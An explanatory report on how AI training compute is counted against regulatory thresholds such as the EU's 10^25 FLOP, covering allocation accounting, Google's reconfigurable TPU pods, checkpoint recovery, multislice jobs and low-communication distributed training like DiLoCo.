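# Auditing training compute under reporting thresholds when jobs run on reconfigurable hardware

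## What is training compute, and how can one job have several allocations?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. Training means repeatedly running text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

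Several governments impose legal duties when that total exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 operations. The hardware doesn't display a model's total, so it has to be calculated from records of which chips were used to train the model, for how long and how heavily. Those records are more complicated in modern data centres, because operators can regroup chips for each job, through software or by switching the optical links between them. One model may therefore move through several groups of chips during training, of different sizes and sometimes in different places.

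### Why laws count operations

Regulators would ideally test models for dangerous capabilities directly, but these often come to light only after training or even after release, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). By then, someone may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because a developer has to budget for it before the run starts. It also loosely tracks capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows, though what the model can then do in practice is harder to forecast. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) therefore concludes that a threshold should serve as a first trigger for closer scrutiny and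 shouldn't by itself determine which rules a model faces.

Training compute is only a loose measure of a model's capabilities. Techniques applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would, according to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Better algorithms add the equivalent of another doubling of compute about every nine months. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Beyond Training* (2026) proposes keeping thresholds as a pre-screen and using other criteria for rules on models already in use.

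Those objections concern where a threshold should sit and what should accompany it. Counting the compute is a separate problem, and it weakens one argument for thresholds. Heim holds that a compute threshold is hard to dodge because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. That is true of total compute, but a developer can split the same total into several stretches and get much the same model, so the argument holds only if someone adds the stretches together.

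### Accelerators, jobs and allocations

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Training a large model takes thousands of them at once. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the usual ways to divide the work. In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of data, then they all pool their corrections to the weights. When the model is too big for one chip's memory, the developer also splits the model, putting different layers, or pieces of one layer, on different chips. Either way, the chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. A slice is a group of accelerators within a larger system, joined to act as one machine for one job.

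The scheduler is the software that assigns accelerators to jobs and sets when each job runs. An allocation is a set of accelerators that the scheduler assigns to a job for a period of time. Cloud customers typically request an allocation in advance by declaring the number of machines, the type of accelerator and the duration, and the provider reserves the hardware.

An allocation can end long before the model is fully trained, because the booked time runs out, machines break, or the operator wants the chips for something more urgent. The developer need not lose much work when this happens, because developers save checkpoints during training. A checkpoint is a set of files containing a copy of the partly trained model. The developer can load it onto a larger slice, a smaller one, or one in another building, and resume training there.

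Laws draw the limits of a training run differently, but here it means all the computation that produces one set of model weights. A run may therefore contain many allocations, with each one resuming from a checkpoint saved by the one before. A scheduler's log lists allocations, but it may not show which ones contributed to the same model.

### From speed to quantity

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, a sum or product of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Laws usually count operations on whole numbers as well, and here FLOP covers both. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast hardware is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens a quantity of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day does about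 10^20 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Some rules set limits on a computing cluster's speed, which doesn't measure how much work the cluster has done.

To get from speed to quantity, multiply:

**training compute (FLOP) = number of accelerators × peak speed of each (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)**

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the class of broadly capable models to which the EU threshold applies. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It is always well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50%, according to *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to the methods behind its figures. Peak speed depends on the number format, because a chip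 performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the calculation must use the peak for the format that the job used.

One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, which each have a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated without considering the hardware. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model processes in training. This estimate won't exactly match one based on the hardware. For instance, chips sometimes calculate intermediate results twice to save memory, and the Commission lets developers leave out that repeated work. But a large disagreement would be a reason to check both estimates more closely.

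### A sample run

A hypothetical training run uses accelerators that each peak at 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the H100, and run at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a single accelerator would take about 790 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The job uses 8,192 accelerators for the first 20 days, 6,144 for the next 10, and 8,192 again for the last 30.

| Allocation | Accelerators | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
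|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,192 | 20 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 57% |
| Second | 6,144 | 10 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |
| Third | 8,192 | 30 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 85% |
| Whole run | | 60 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 163% |

The calculation for the first line is 8,192 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1,728,000 seconds. No single allocation reaches 10^25, but the run as a whole comfortably exceeds it. The total crosses 10^25 on day 38, about a week into the third allocation, when the hardware does not change.

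The run's total compute exceeds the threshold even if utilisation is somewhat lower than 40%. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 2.0 × 10^25 at 50%, and it would fall under the threshold only if utilisation were below about 25%. Whether a single allocation exceeds the threshold is more sensitive to utilisation, since at 50% the third allocation would exceed it by itself.

Under the European Commission's instructions, a developer whose job changes size applies the formula to each period in which the number of chips stays constant, then sums the results. This is enough to calculate the job's training compute, at least if the developer knows about all the periods and intends to report them.

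Runs of this kind may well become more common. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute and found that, in a typical year, accelerators per run increased by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53, and hardware speed by only 1.41. Longer jobs on more chips have more chances to be interrupted, moved or resized.

### Who adds the parts together?

The developer is the obvious candidate to calculate the total, because it planned the run, holds the checkpoints, and knows how many weights and tokens were involved. If the sample model had 200 billion weights and was trained on 13.6 trillion tokens, the second method would give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP without any scheduler records. The developer can also do this calculation early. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's two-week deadline for notice starts when a model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it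 will. For a planned run of 60 days, that could be well before day 38. But the developer also takes on duties if the total is high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that existing rules rely on self-reported figures from developers, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical means of checking them.

A cloud provider has less of a stake in the answer, and it records the other half of the evidence, which is how many accelerators a customer had and for how long. Seferis and Fist note that it generally does not collect the customer's code, data or training settings, since that would breach the customer's privacy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that providers apply the compute formula to each customer's jobs, add up the results and check them against the accelerator-hours billed. Where a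 provider can't measure utilisation, it would assume a default value or infer one from power consumption. The sample run would appear in such an account as about 11.3 million accelerator-hours. However, that is the customer's total, which matches the total for a model only if the customer trained a single model, did nothing else with the chips, and used no other provider.

An outside auditor could try to reconcile both sets of records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this kind of work compute accounting, which means systematically tracking the use of computing power to confirm that it went where the company claims and to make an undisclosed run less likely. The paper acknowledges that this is technically hard, and that in lighter audits, auditors will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

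### Undercounts, innocent and otherwise

The simplest way to underreport a total by accident is to leave out an allocation. An engineer who looks up the job that produced the sample model's final weights will find the third allocation and report 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

The total also depends on counting conventions. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and Epoch AI warns that some measuring tools count the pair as one operation, while manufacturers' peak speeds usually count it as two. Mixing these up can halve the answer, which would put the whole sample run at 8.1 × 10^24. There is also no agreed standard for what belongs in the total. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage on general data, whereas the EU figure also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training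 data. Heim recommends counting only pre-training because he considers measuring everything impractical, and he doesn't think the method's accuracy matters much when each generation of models uses about ten times the compute of the last. That seems fair for a model far above or below the threshold, but halving the count for a model at 1.6 times the threshold would put it below. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move the sample total across the threshold, but it could move the third allocation across if that were counted alone.

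Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that the name comes from finance, where money launderers break a large transaction into small ones so that none triggers a report. The most straightforward form that Seferis and Fist list is a series of consecutive jobs, each under the threshold and each starting from the partly trained weights of the job before. They also consider it the most economically feasible, because the technical work hardly changes.

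The sample run also fits this pattern. Suppose an operator cut the job to 6,144 accelerators for ten days because a row of machines needed repair, or a developer booked three separate jobs so that none would reach 10^25 FLOP. The scheduler's log could look much the same in both cases. The developer's purpose makes the second case structuring and would matter a good deal for any penalty, but training the model took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP either way.

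## How does reconfigurable hardware assign accelerators to one training job?

The best-documented reconfigurable system is Google's TPU v4, which has run in production since 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the hardware, and *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that manages it. The chip is now several generations old. Google's newer systems still use optical switches to regroup chips, but the company has published much less about how it runs those systems.

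Google's earlier systems had fixed wiring. In a TPU v3 pod, which contained 1,024 chips, a job that needed 256 chips therefore had to wait until 256 neighbouring chips were all working and idle. One broken machine or a few small jobs scattered around the pod could make a block unavailable. In TPU v4, the chips in a large job no longer need to be neighbours.

### Cubes, pods and switches

Google puts four TPU v4 chips in each machine and sixteen machines in each rack. Electrical cables inside the rack join the 64 chips into a 4×4×4 cube, and these cables stay the same from job to job. A pod, the largest set of accelerators that one fast internal network can join, has 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips.

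Optical fibres connect the cubes. Each of a cube's six faces has 16 links, making 96 in all, and every link leads to an optical circuit switch, which uses tiny mirrors to reflect light from one fibre into another. Tilting a mirror changes which two fibres are joined, and therefore which chips have a direct connection. The switch passes everything from one fibre to its partner until the mirrors move again, without reading each packet of data to route it as an ordinary network switch does.

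Most slices of a cube or more are three-dimensional toruses, grids whose opposite edges connect, so data leaving on the right comes back in on the left. This requires links from opposite faces of a cube to connect to the same switch. Each cube's 96 links therefore run in pairs to 48 switches, and each switch has 128 working ports, two for every cube in the pod.

Because every switch connects to every cube, a job can use any free cubes. Joining two cubes at opposite ends of the hall takes the same mirror movement as joining two adjacent cubes. Zu and colleagues note that the software can put any cube in any position within a slice.

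The cube is the smallest unit that the switches can regroup, because it contains no mirrors. According to Jouppi and colleagues, a cubic block gives the best bandwidth across the middle of the network, which suggested blocks of 64 or 512 chips. Google picked 64 because that many chips and their host machines fit in one rack.

A slice of one or more cubes can have any shape whose sides are multiples of four chips. For example, a user could request 192 chips as a 4×4×12 block. A job that needs fewer than 64 chips gets part of a cube and does not use the switches. In a sample from one day in November 2022, 29% of slices had fewer than 64 chips, another 14% were exactly one cube, and about 8% had between 2,048 and 3,072 chips.

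### From request to running slice

Suppose a developer at Google wants 512 chips arranged as 8×8×8, which takes eight cubes. The request goes to Borg, Google's cluster scheduler. The developer specifies the shape and usually the location, but not the individual chips.

Borg queues the request until the job is eligible to run, then selects eight cubes and publishes the list. A separate program, the Pod Manager, regularly checks for new lists. It gives each cube a position in the slice and calculates which faces must be connected. In this example, each of the 48 switches needs eight connections, or 384 in total, and the Pod Manager makes only those that aren't already in place. If a fault makes a connection impossible, the Pod Manager rejects the list and Borg proposes other cubes.

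Once the optical links are working, Borg sends the program to the job's 128 machines. Each machine runs a health check, which includes a small sample workload. Software inside the job then maps the network, confirms that it matches the requested shape, and numbers every chip. A compiler turns the model into programs for the individual chips, and training starts.

The chip's number applies only within one job, so the same chip may have a different number in its next job. Its cube has a separate identifier that is unique across Google and doesn't depend on any job. An auditor would need that identifier to follow hardware from one allocation to the next.

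Zu and colleagues report that each day Google's TPU v4 systems receive thousands of training jobs and the switches in each pod make many tens of thousands of connection changes. A complete pod has 3,072 optical connections (64 on each of 48 switches), so each connection must change about ten or more times a day on average. Some of these changes happen when Borg reschedules large, long-running jobs around maintenance and breakdowns.

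The mirrors that do the rewiring move in milliseconds, but regrouping cubes into a new shape takes around 10 seconds, according to HackerNoon's reprint of Google's technical report on its Gemini models. Restarting a job takes longer. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, a set of slides on a later TPU, show a rescheduling delay of minutes in a job that runs for months. Even a job that stopped for ten minutes every day would lose less than 1% of its time, plus any work done since its last checkpoint.

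### When a cube fails

Because the chips depend on each other's results, the whole job stops if one of them does. In an average TPU v4 pod, 0.08% of machines fail each day. A pod has 1,024 machines, so that is nearly one failure a day.

Monitoring software on each machine detects the fault and reports it to Borg, which notifies the job so that it can save a checkpoint if there is time. Borg marks the machine as unavailable and reschedules the job on healthy cubes. The Pod Manager connects the replacement cube, and training resumes from the latest checkpoint. The slice keeps the same size and shape, but at least 64 of its chips are different, even if only one machine with four chips failed. After repair and testing, the old cube rejoins the pool and may well be assigned to somebody else's job.

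Replacing a cube of chips during a job requires a spare. According to the Gemini technical report, Google kept a small number of spare cubes in each pod for breakdowns and maintenance while training Gemini Ultra. The spare chips did no training while they waited, so counting every reserved chip for the full length of the run would overstate its compute.

Borg also moves jobs whose hardware is working. It may pack several small jobs into fewer cubes, or move a larger job to a different pod to make room for a very large one.

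When a switch breaks, every cube in the pod loses a pair of links at the same position. This should happen to a given pod about once every 50 days, based on Zu and colleagues' daily failure rate of 0.04% per switch. Software can route data around the missing links, and 95% of training jobs opt in to this. In tests on nine workloads, rerouting made training steps between 0.5% and 8.6% longer, and 2.6% longer for the one large language model. In the compute formula, this slowdown appears as slightly lower utilisation on the same number of chips.

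On TPU v4, each job keeps a single wiring pattern, and replacing a cube means restarting the job. Jouppi and colleagues say the switches don't require this. Zu and colleagues planned to let a job continue almost undisturbed by bringing in a spare cube and copying the chips' working state directly into it, without saving a checkpoint. That would remove one of the signs an outsider could use to tell that the run had changed hardware.

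### How much the switches help

Jouppi and colleagues modelled the benefit by estimating goodput, the share of the pod's capacity that does useful work. They assumed that the host machines, each serving four chips, were available 99.0%, 99.5% or 99.9% of the time. For slices of 1,024 chips, goodput was 75% at both 99.0% and 99.5% availability, mostly because four such slices would need all 64 cubes to be healthy at once. The operator therefore runs three slices and keeps the remaining quarter of the pod as spares.

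If hosts fail independently and each works 99% of the time, all 16 hosts in a cube work at once roughly 85% of the time (0.99^16). On average, about 54 of the 64 cubes are usable, enough for three slices of 16 cubes. With fixed wiring, a particular block of 1,024 chips needs the same 256 hosts to work at once, which happens only about 8% of the time (0.99^256). If each host worked 99.9% of the time, that would rise to 77%. Jouppi and colleagues likewise found that a pod without optical switches needs hosts that work 99.9% of the time for reasonable goodput.

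Zu and colleagues measured availability on pods in use. On TPU v3, it fell steeply as jobs approached 1,024 chips, while on TPU v4 it was still about 94% for jobs of roughly 50 cubes, or 3,200 chips, and declined for larger jobs. They report that with routing around failed switches, system availability in production was 99.98% and about 1% of training jobs had a hardware outage.

The 75%, 94% and 99.98% figures mix two measures, so they don't show steady progress on one scale. Goodput measures how much of the pod is doing useful work, while availability measures whether users can get working hardware. A pod can be available almost all the time while a quarter of it sits idle as spares. All three figures are Google's own, for its own machines. The idle quarter is probably the most useful detail for compute accounting, because it shows that a healthy pod can do much less work than its capacity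 allows without anyone hiding anything.

### Google's current systems

Google announced the release of its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in November 2025 (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025, *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*). An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The eighth generation followed in April 2026 as two systems, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i mainly for running finished models. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

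The table below shows how long each pod would take to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier sample run. The TPU v4 peak speed comes from *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). BF16 and FP4 are 16-bit and 4-bit number formats.

| System | Chips per pod | Peak per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Peak per pod (10^18 FLOP/s) | Days to 10^25 FLOP |
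|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 275 (BF16) | 1.1 | 257 |
| TPU v5p | 8,960 | 459 (BF16) | 4.1 | 70 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 256 | 918 (BF16) | 0.24 | 1,231 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 2,307 (BF16) | 21 | 14 |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 12,600 (FP4) | 121 | 2.4 |

The TPU 8t figure makes the chip look faster than it would be in training, because its peak is for 4-bit numbers. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by Google's engineers, notes that parts of the computation need longer formats. The comparison between TPU v4 and Ironwood is fairer, since both peaks are for BF16. On TPU v4, a run of 10^25 operations would have occupied an entire pod for more than eight months. A quarter of an Ironwood pod could do it in under eight weeks, so a run large enough to cross the threshold can now share a pod with many other jobs.

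The slice size a customer can request depends on the service as well as the hardware. *Ironwood*, Google's announcement of the chip, described two configurations for cloud customers, one with 256 chips and one with 9,216. The current documentation lists slices of 4, 8, 16 and 32 chips, then a full cube, then larger blocks with sides in multiples of four, up to the whole pod. But the managed "Autopilot" version of Google's Kubernetes service limits slices to 2,048 Ironwood chips, according to Google Cloud's *Plan TPUs in GKE*. The equivalent limit for TPU v5p, which has 8,960 chips in a pod, is 6,144.

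On TPU 8t, the optical switches can still form slices of any size or shape. ServeTheHome reports that when a chip fails, the system drops it, allocates a spare and restarts from a checkpoint. Faulty links are less disruptive. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the system routes around them without interrupting the job, so a link fault need not produce a new allocation. He also gives Google's design target of over 97% goodput, which shouldn't be compared with the measured figures for TPU v4.

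TPU 8i has a different network, called Boardfly, in which data needs at most seven hops between any two chips, compared with 16 in a torus of 1,024 chips. Four chips form a board, copper cables join eight boards into a group of 32 chips, and optical switches join up to 36 groups. A full pod therefore has 1,152 chips, but Gupta and Mugazambi also describe it as having up to 1,024 active chips. The other 128 are presumably spares. Either number would be a defensible answer on a form that requires the size of the cluster.

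In November 2026, Vahdat announced two more systems in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, but with the Boardfly network and different host processors (Kumari, *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips*). Google calls these new "systems", not new chips. It explains, in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), that designing a chip takes years, whereas a system brings together the computing, networking and storage around one. The same silicon can therefore appear in an operator's inventory under two product names.

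Some of this hardware is not on sale yet. In April 2026, Vahdat promised general availability of TPU 8t and 8i later in the year. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists Ironwood as generally available and TPU 8i Max as coming soon.

### Dividing accelerators by software alone

Operators can also regroup chips without changing the wiring. Google does this for jobs smaller than a cube. If a job needs a single TPU v4 chip, Borg lets the program access only that chip and disables the chip's links to the others in the machine.

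Nvidia's GPUs communicate through electronic switches, which read and forward packets, so any GPU on the network can reach any other. An NVLink domain is a set of GPUs joined by Nvidia's fastest links, such as the 72 GPUs in one of its NVL72 racks. Administrators can divide a domain into partitions without moving cables or mirrors, using software settings that block traffic between the partitions. They can merge the partitions later.

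Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, or MIG, also lets operators split a single GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own share of the memory and processing units. Few developers would want to train a very large model on fractions of chips, so MIG matters little for runs near 10^25 operations. But it can lead to errors in counting GPU-hours if an hour on one instance is counted as an hour on a full GPU.

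Ironwood can cause the opposite confusion. Google Cloud explains that each Ironwood chip consists of two halves that programming tools treat as separate devices, so a machine with four chips appears as eight devices. Multiplying the number of devices by the peak speed of a whole chip would double the estimate of training compute.

In other organisations' data centres, the schedulers Slurm and Kubernetes do much the same work as Borg. Slurm, which is common on university and government clusters, takes a request for a number of machines and a time limit, then assigns suitable machines when they come free. Kubernetes starts programs on available machines, and operators can add a queue that holds a training job until all the machines it needs are available. On such a cluster, the group of chips assigned to a job may exist only as an entry in the scheduler's records.

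The problem of adding up allocations doesn't depend on optical switches, because a Slurm job can stop and then continue on more or fewer machines without any rewiring. Optical switches add the ability to build very large, fast slices from scattered cubes and to replace part of a slice in seconds.

### Wired size and possible size

Rewiring changes which chips are neighbours and how many belong to a slice, which can affect how quickly a job runs. Jouppi and colleagues describe speedups of 1.2 to 2.3 times from changing the slice's shape together with the model's settings. They also report a large language model that averaged about 60% of peak speed on TPU v4, above the usual 30 to 50%. A provider that assumed 40% when estimating that job's compute would have reported about a third too little.

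Regrouping chips changes neither their physical identity nor their peak speed in a given number format, so it makes a job's total compute harder to trace but doesn't change how it is calculated. Sixteen TPU v4 cubes running for ten days at 40% utilisation perform about 9.7 × 10^22 operations. The total is the same if 40 different cubes take turns, as long as 16 are working at any time.

A pod's size as a cluster is less definite. A TPU v4 pod might have one slice of 32 cubes, two slices of eight, eight single-cube jobs and eight spare cubes. The largest slice has 2,048 chips and a peak of 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the operator cleared the other jobs and every cube was healthy, the switches could connect all 4,096 chips and double that peak. A rule that limits the speed of a "cluster" would have to specify whether the limit applies to the chips currently wired together or to all the chips that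 could be.

The number of chips that could work on one training job depends on which network is counted. A TPU 8t pod joins 9,600 chips on its fastest links, but a second network called Virgo can connect more than 134,000, about 14 times as many. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's software can extend a single training cluster to over a million chips. A rule that counted every chip that could work on the same model might count most of the chips the operator owns.

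The sample run from the previous section would fit inside one Ironwood pod. Its first allocation of 8,192 chips would take 128 of the pod's 144 cubes, its second would take 96, and its third would take 128. The third allocation would reuse at least 112 cubes from the first, because the pod has only 16 others. If the scheduler moved the job to a different pod after the second allocation, the first and third allocations would share no cubes.

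## When is a job that changes size or place still one training run?

The sample run's third allocation may use none of the chips from its first, but it can't start without the weights those chips produced. If someone deleted every copy of the weights on day 30, the developer would have to start over. This dependence makes the three allocations one run, and it can hold across much bigger changes than a move to another pod.

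### Saving, reloading and continuing

A checkpoint contains the weights and the optimiser state, both of which a job needs to resume properly. The optimiser state is mainly running averages of past corrections, which the training program uses to calculate the next correction. When a new allocation starts, the software divides the saved state among however many chips the job now has.

*What happens when one machine dies* describes a small-scale recovery test in which Google trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights on 48 chips in three slices, then deliberately killed a worker program on one slice. The software took about 13 seconds to detect the failure, by which time the step counter had reached 3,388. Once a replacement worker was ready, the software loaded the checkpoint from step 3,300 and completed step 3,301 less than two minutes after the failure.

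The chips therefore computed 88 steps twice. An estimate based on chip-hours includes both attempts, while an estimate based on weights and tokens includes only one. The difference here was only about 14 seconds of work because the job saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. By default, the training software saves one every 10,000 steps, so an unexpected failure would waste 5,000 steps on average.

Planned interruptions waste less compute than unplanned ones. Google's Pathways software lets one program control chips in many slices, and Google uses it to train Gemini, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud*. When Pathways receives notice that a job is about to lose its chips, it first saves the job's current state, according to Google Cloud's *Resilient training with Pathways*.

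Some recoveries don't use a stored file. When training the first Gemini models, Google kept spare copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from an intact copy after a hardware failure, according to *Gemini* (2023).

### One job on several slices

A job can also use several slices at once, which Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview* calls Multislice. Chips in the same slice communicate over fast direct links. To reach another slice, a chip passes data to its host machine, which sends it over the slower data-centre network. Developers therefore keep the most communication-heavy work inside each slice. Between slices they typically use data parallelism, with one full copy of the model per slice.

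With TPU v4, this allows a job to use more than the 4,096 chips in a pod. Smaller jobs may use it too, because several small slices are often available sooner than one large slice. A customer can ask for up to 256 slices in a single request, and each slice gets its own identifier.

Google trained the 7-billion-weight version of Gemma, for example, on 4,096 chips in 16 separate pods, with a single Python process directing the entire run, according to *Gemma* (2024). Someone who counted each pod separately would find 16 clusters, each with a sixteenth of the compute.

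In a basic Multislice job, losing one slice stops all the others until a replacement arrives. With elastic training, the software removes the lost slice, redistributes the work so the remaining slices can continue, and adds a slice back when one becomes available. Google used this method for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several 8,960-chip TPU v5p pods in more than one data centre. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole job had to wait for healthy machines. While a failed slice was recovering, the rest of the system ran at about 97% of normal throughput.

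At that rate, treating each change of size as a new allocation becomes impractical. Two interruptions an hour would add up to 2,880 over the sample run's 60 days. Each would change the number of chips twice, once when a slice left and again when it returned, so the European Commission's method would require almost 6,000 calculations. A developer could automate these calculations or simply add up chip-hours from a log.

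The log would also have to record when the chips were idle. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97% for a similar measure on the first Gemini models, which used a smaller system. If a developer measured utilisation only while training steps were running, then applied it to the whole time the chips were booked, the compute estimate for Gemini 2.5 would be about 7% too high.

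### Training in several places

The pods that trained Gemini 2.5 combined their corrections at every step, even though they were in different data centres. This requires fast connections between the sites. Low-communication training allows much slower ones, because separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which works in rounds:

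1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on different data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group calculates how much its weights have changed since the round began, and the groups average those changes.
4. The software uses the average to update the weights from the start of the round, and every group takes a copy of the result.
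5. The next round begins.

For M groups, the averaged change is:

**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)**

Here θ_start denotes the weights at the start of the round, and θ_m denotes group m's weights at the end. Subtracting Δ from θ_start would give a plain average of the M models. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which produces a better model than plain averaging.

The groups can train for a long time without communicating. DiLoCo's developers found that waiting 500 steps between exchanges reduced the model's performance only slightly, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), four workers on different continents trained a model with 1.1 billion weights and typically ran for 67.5 minutes before communicating. If four such groups each performed 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the training compute of their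 shared model would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times what any one site performed.

Splitting a run this way may require more compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. On that estimate, a model that needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP at one site would need 1.2 × 10^25 at eight, which is over the EU threshold. However, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), the study behind the estimate, found that DiLoCo was highly competitive with ordinary training and sometimes better. The penalty probably depends on the size of the model and the number of groups, so a fixed correction factor would be hard to justify.

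In the original DiLoCo, every group must wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program, running on ordinary processors, repeatedly collects a small part of the model from whichever groups, called learners here, are ready, merges the versions and sends back the result. It needs only one learner to proceed, but it waits briefly for others. A learner that has processed more data gets more weight in the merge, and an absent learner gets none. When a learner returns after a long absence, it copies the current state from another learner and continues.

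A run can therefore change size a lot during training. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues started with four learners and added up to twelve more whenever extra chips were assumed to be available. Training took 62% of the original time, with the same total compute and similar test scores.

They also combined two generations of TPU in one run, identified as v5e and v5p in the paper's text but as v6e and v5p in a table caption. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further delays, and the model performed about as well as one whose learners all waited for each other. In 2024, when Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that a threshold applied to each facility would miss a run divided among several, it was still an open question whether training could span different types of hardware. The TPU experiment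 answers that question only for two of Google's chips and a very small model. With 2 billion weights and 26 billion tokens, the run used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. For a larger mixed run, the compute formula would need a separate line for each type of chip, since their peak speeds differ.

Douillard and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion weights, and their results for systems with millions of chips come from simulated failures. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

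### How large these runs have become

Covenant-72B is probably the largest low-communication run with enough published detail to estimate its compute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who connected over the internet and could join or leave freely. Six times the weights times the tokens gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

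The table compares it with three other internet runs and with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. The figures for Pluralis-8B come from *Agora* (2026). The compute for all four internet runs is estimated from the number of weights and training tokens.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
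| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 | | | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000% |

Lidin and colleagues claim the record for both model size and compute, but others could dispute it. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier internet runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the top of that range is slightly above Covenant-72B's compute. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports a model with 107 billion weights, trained over a network of one gigabit per second. Its developer, 0G Labs, calls it the largest decentralised AI system documented so far, according to MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), though having more weights doesn't necessarily mean it used more compute.

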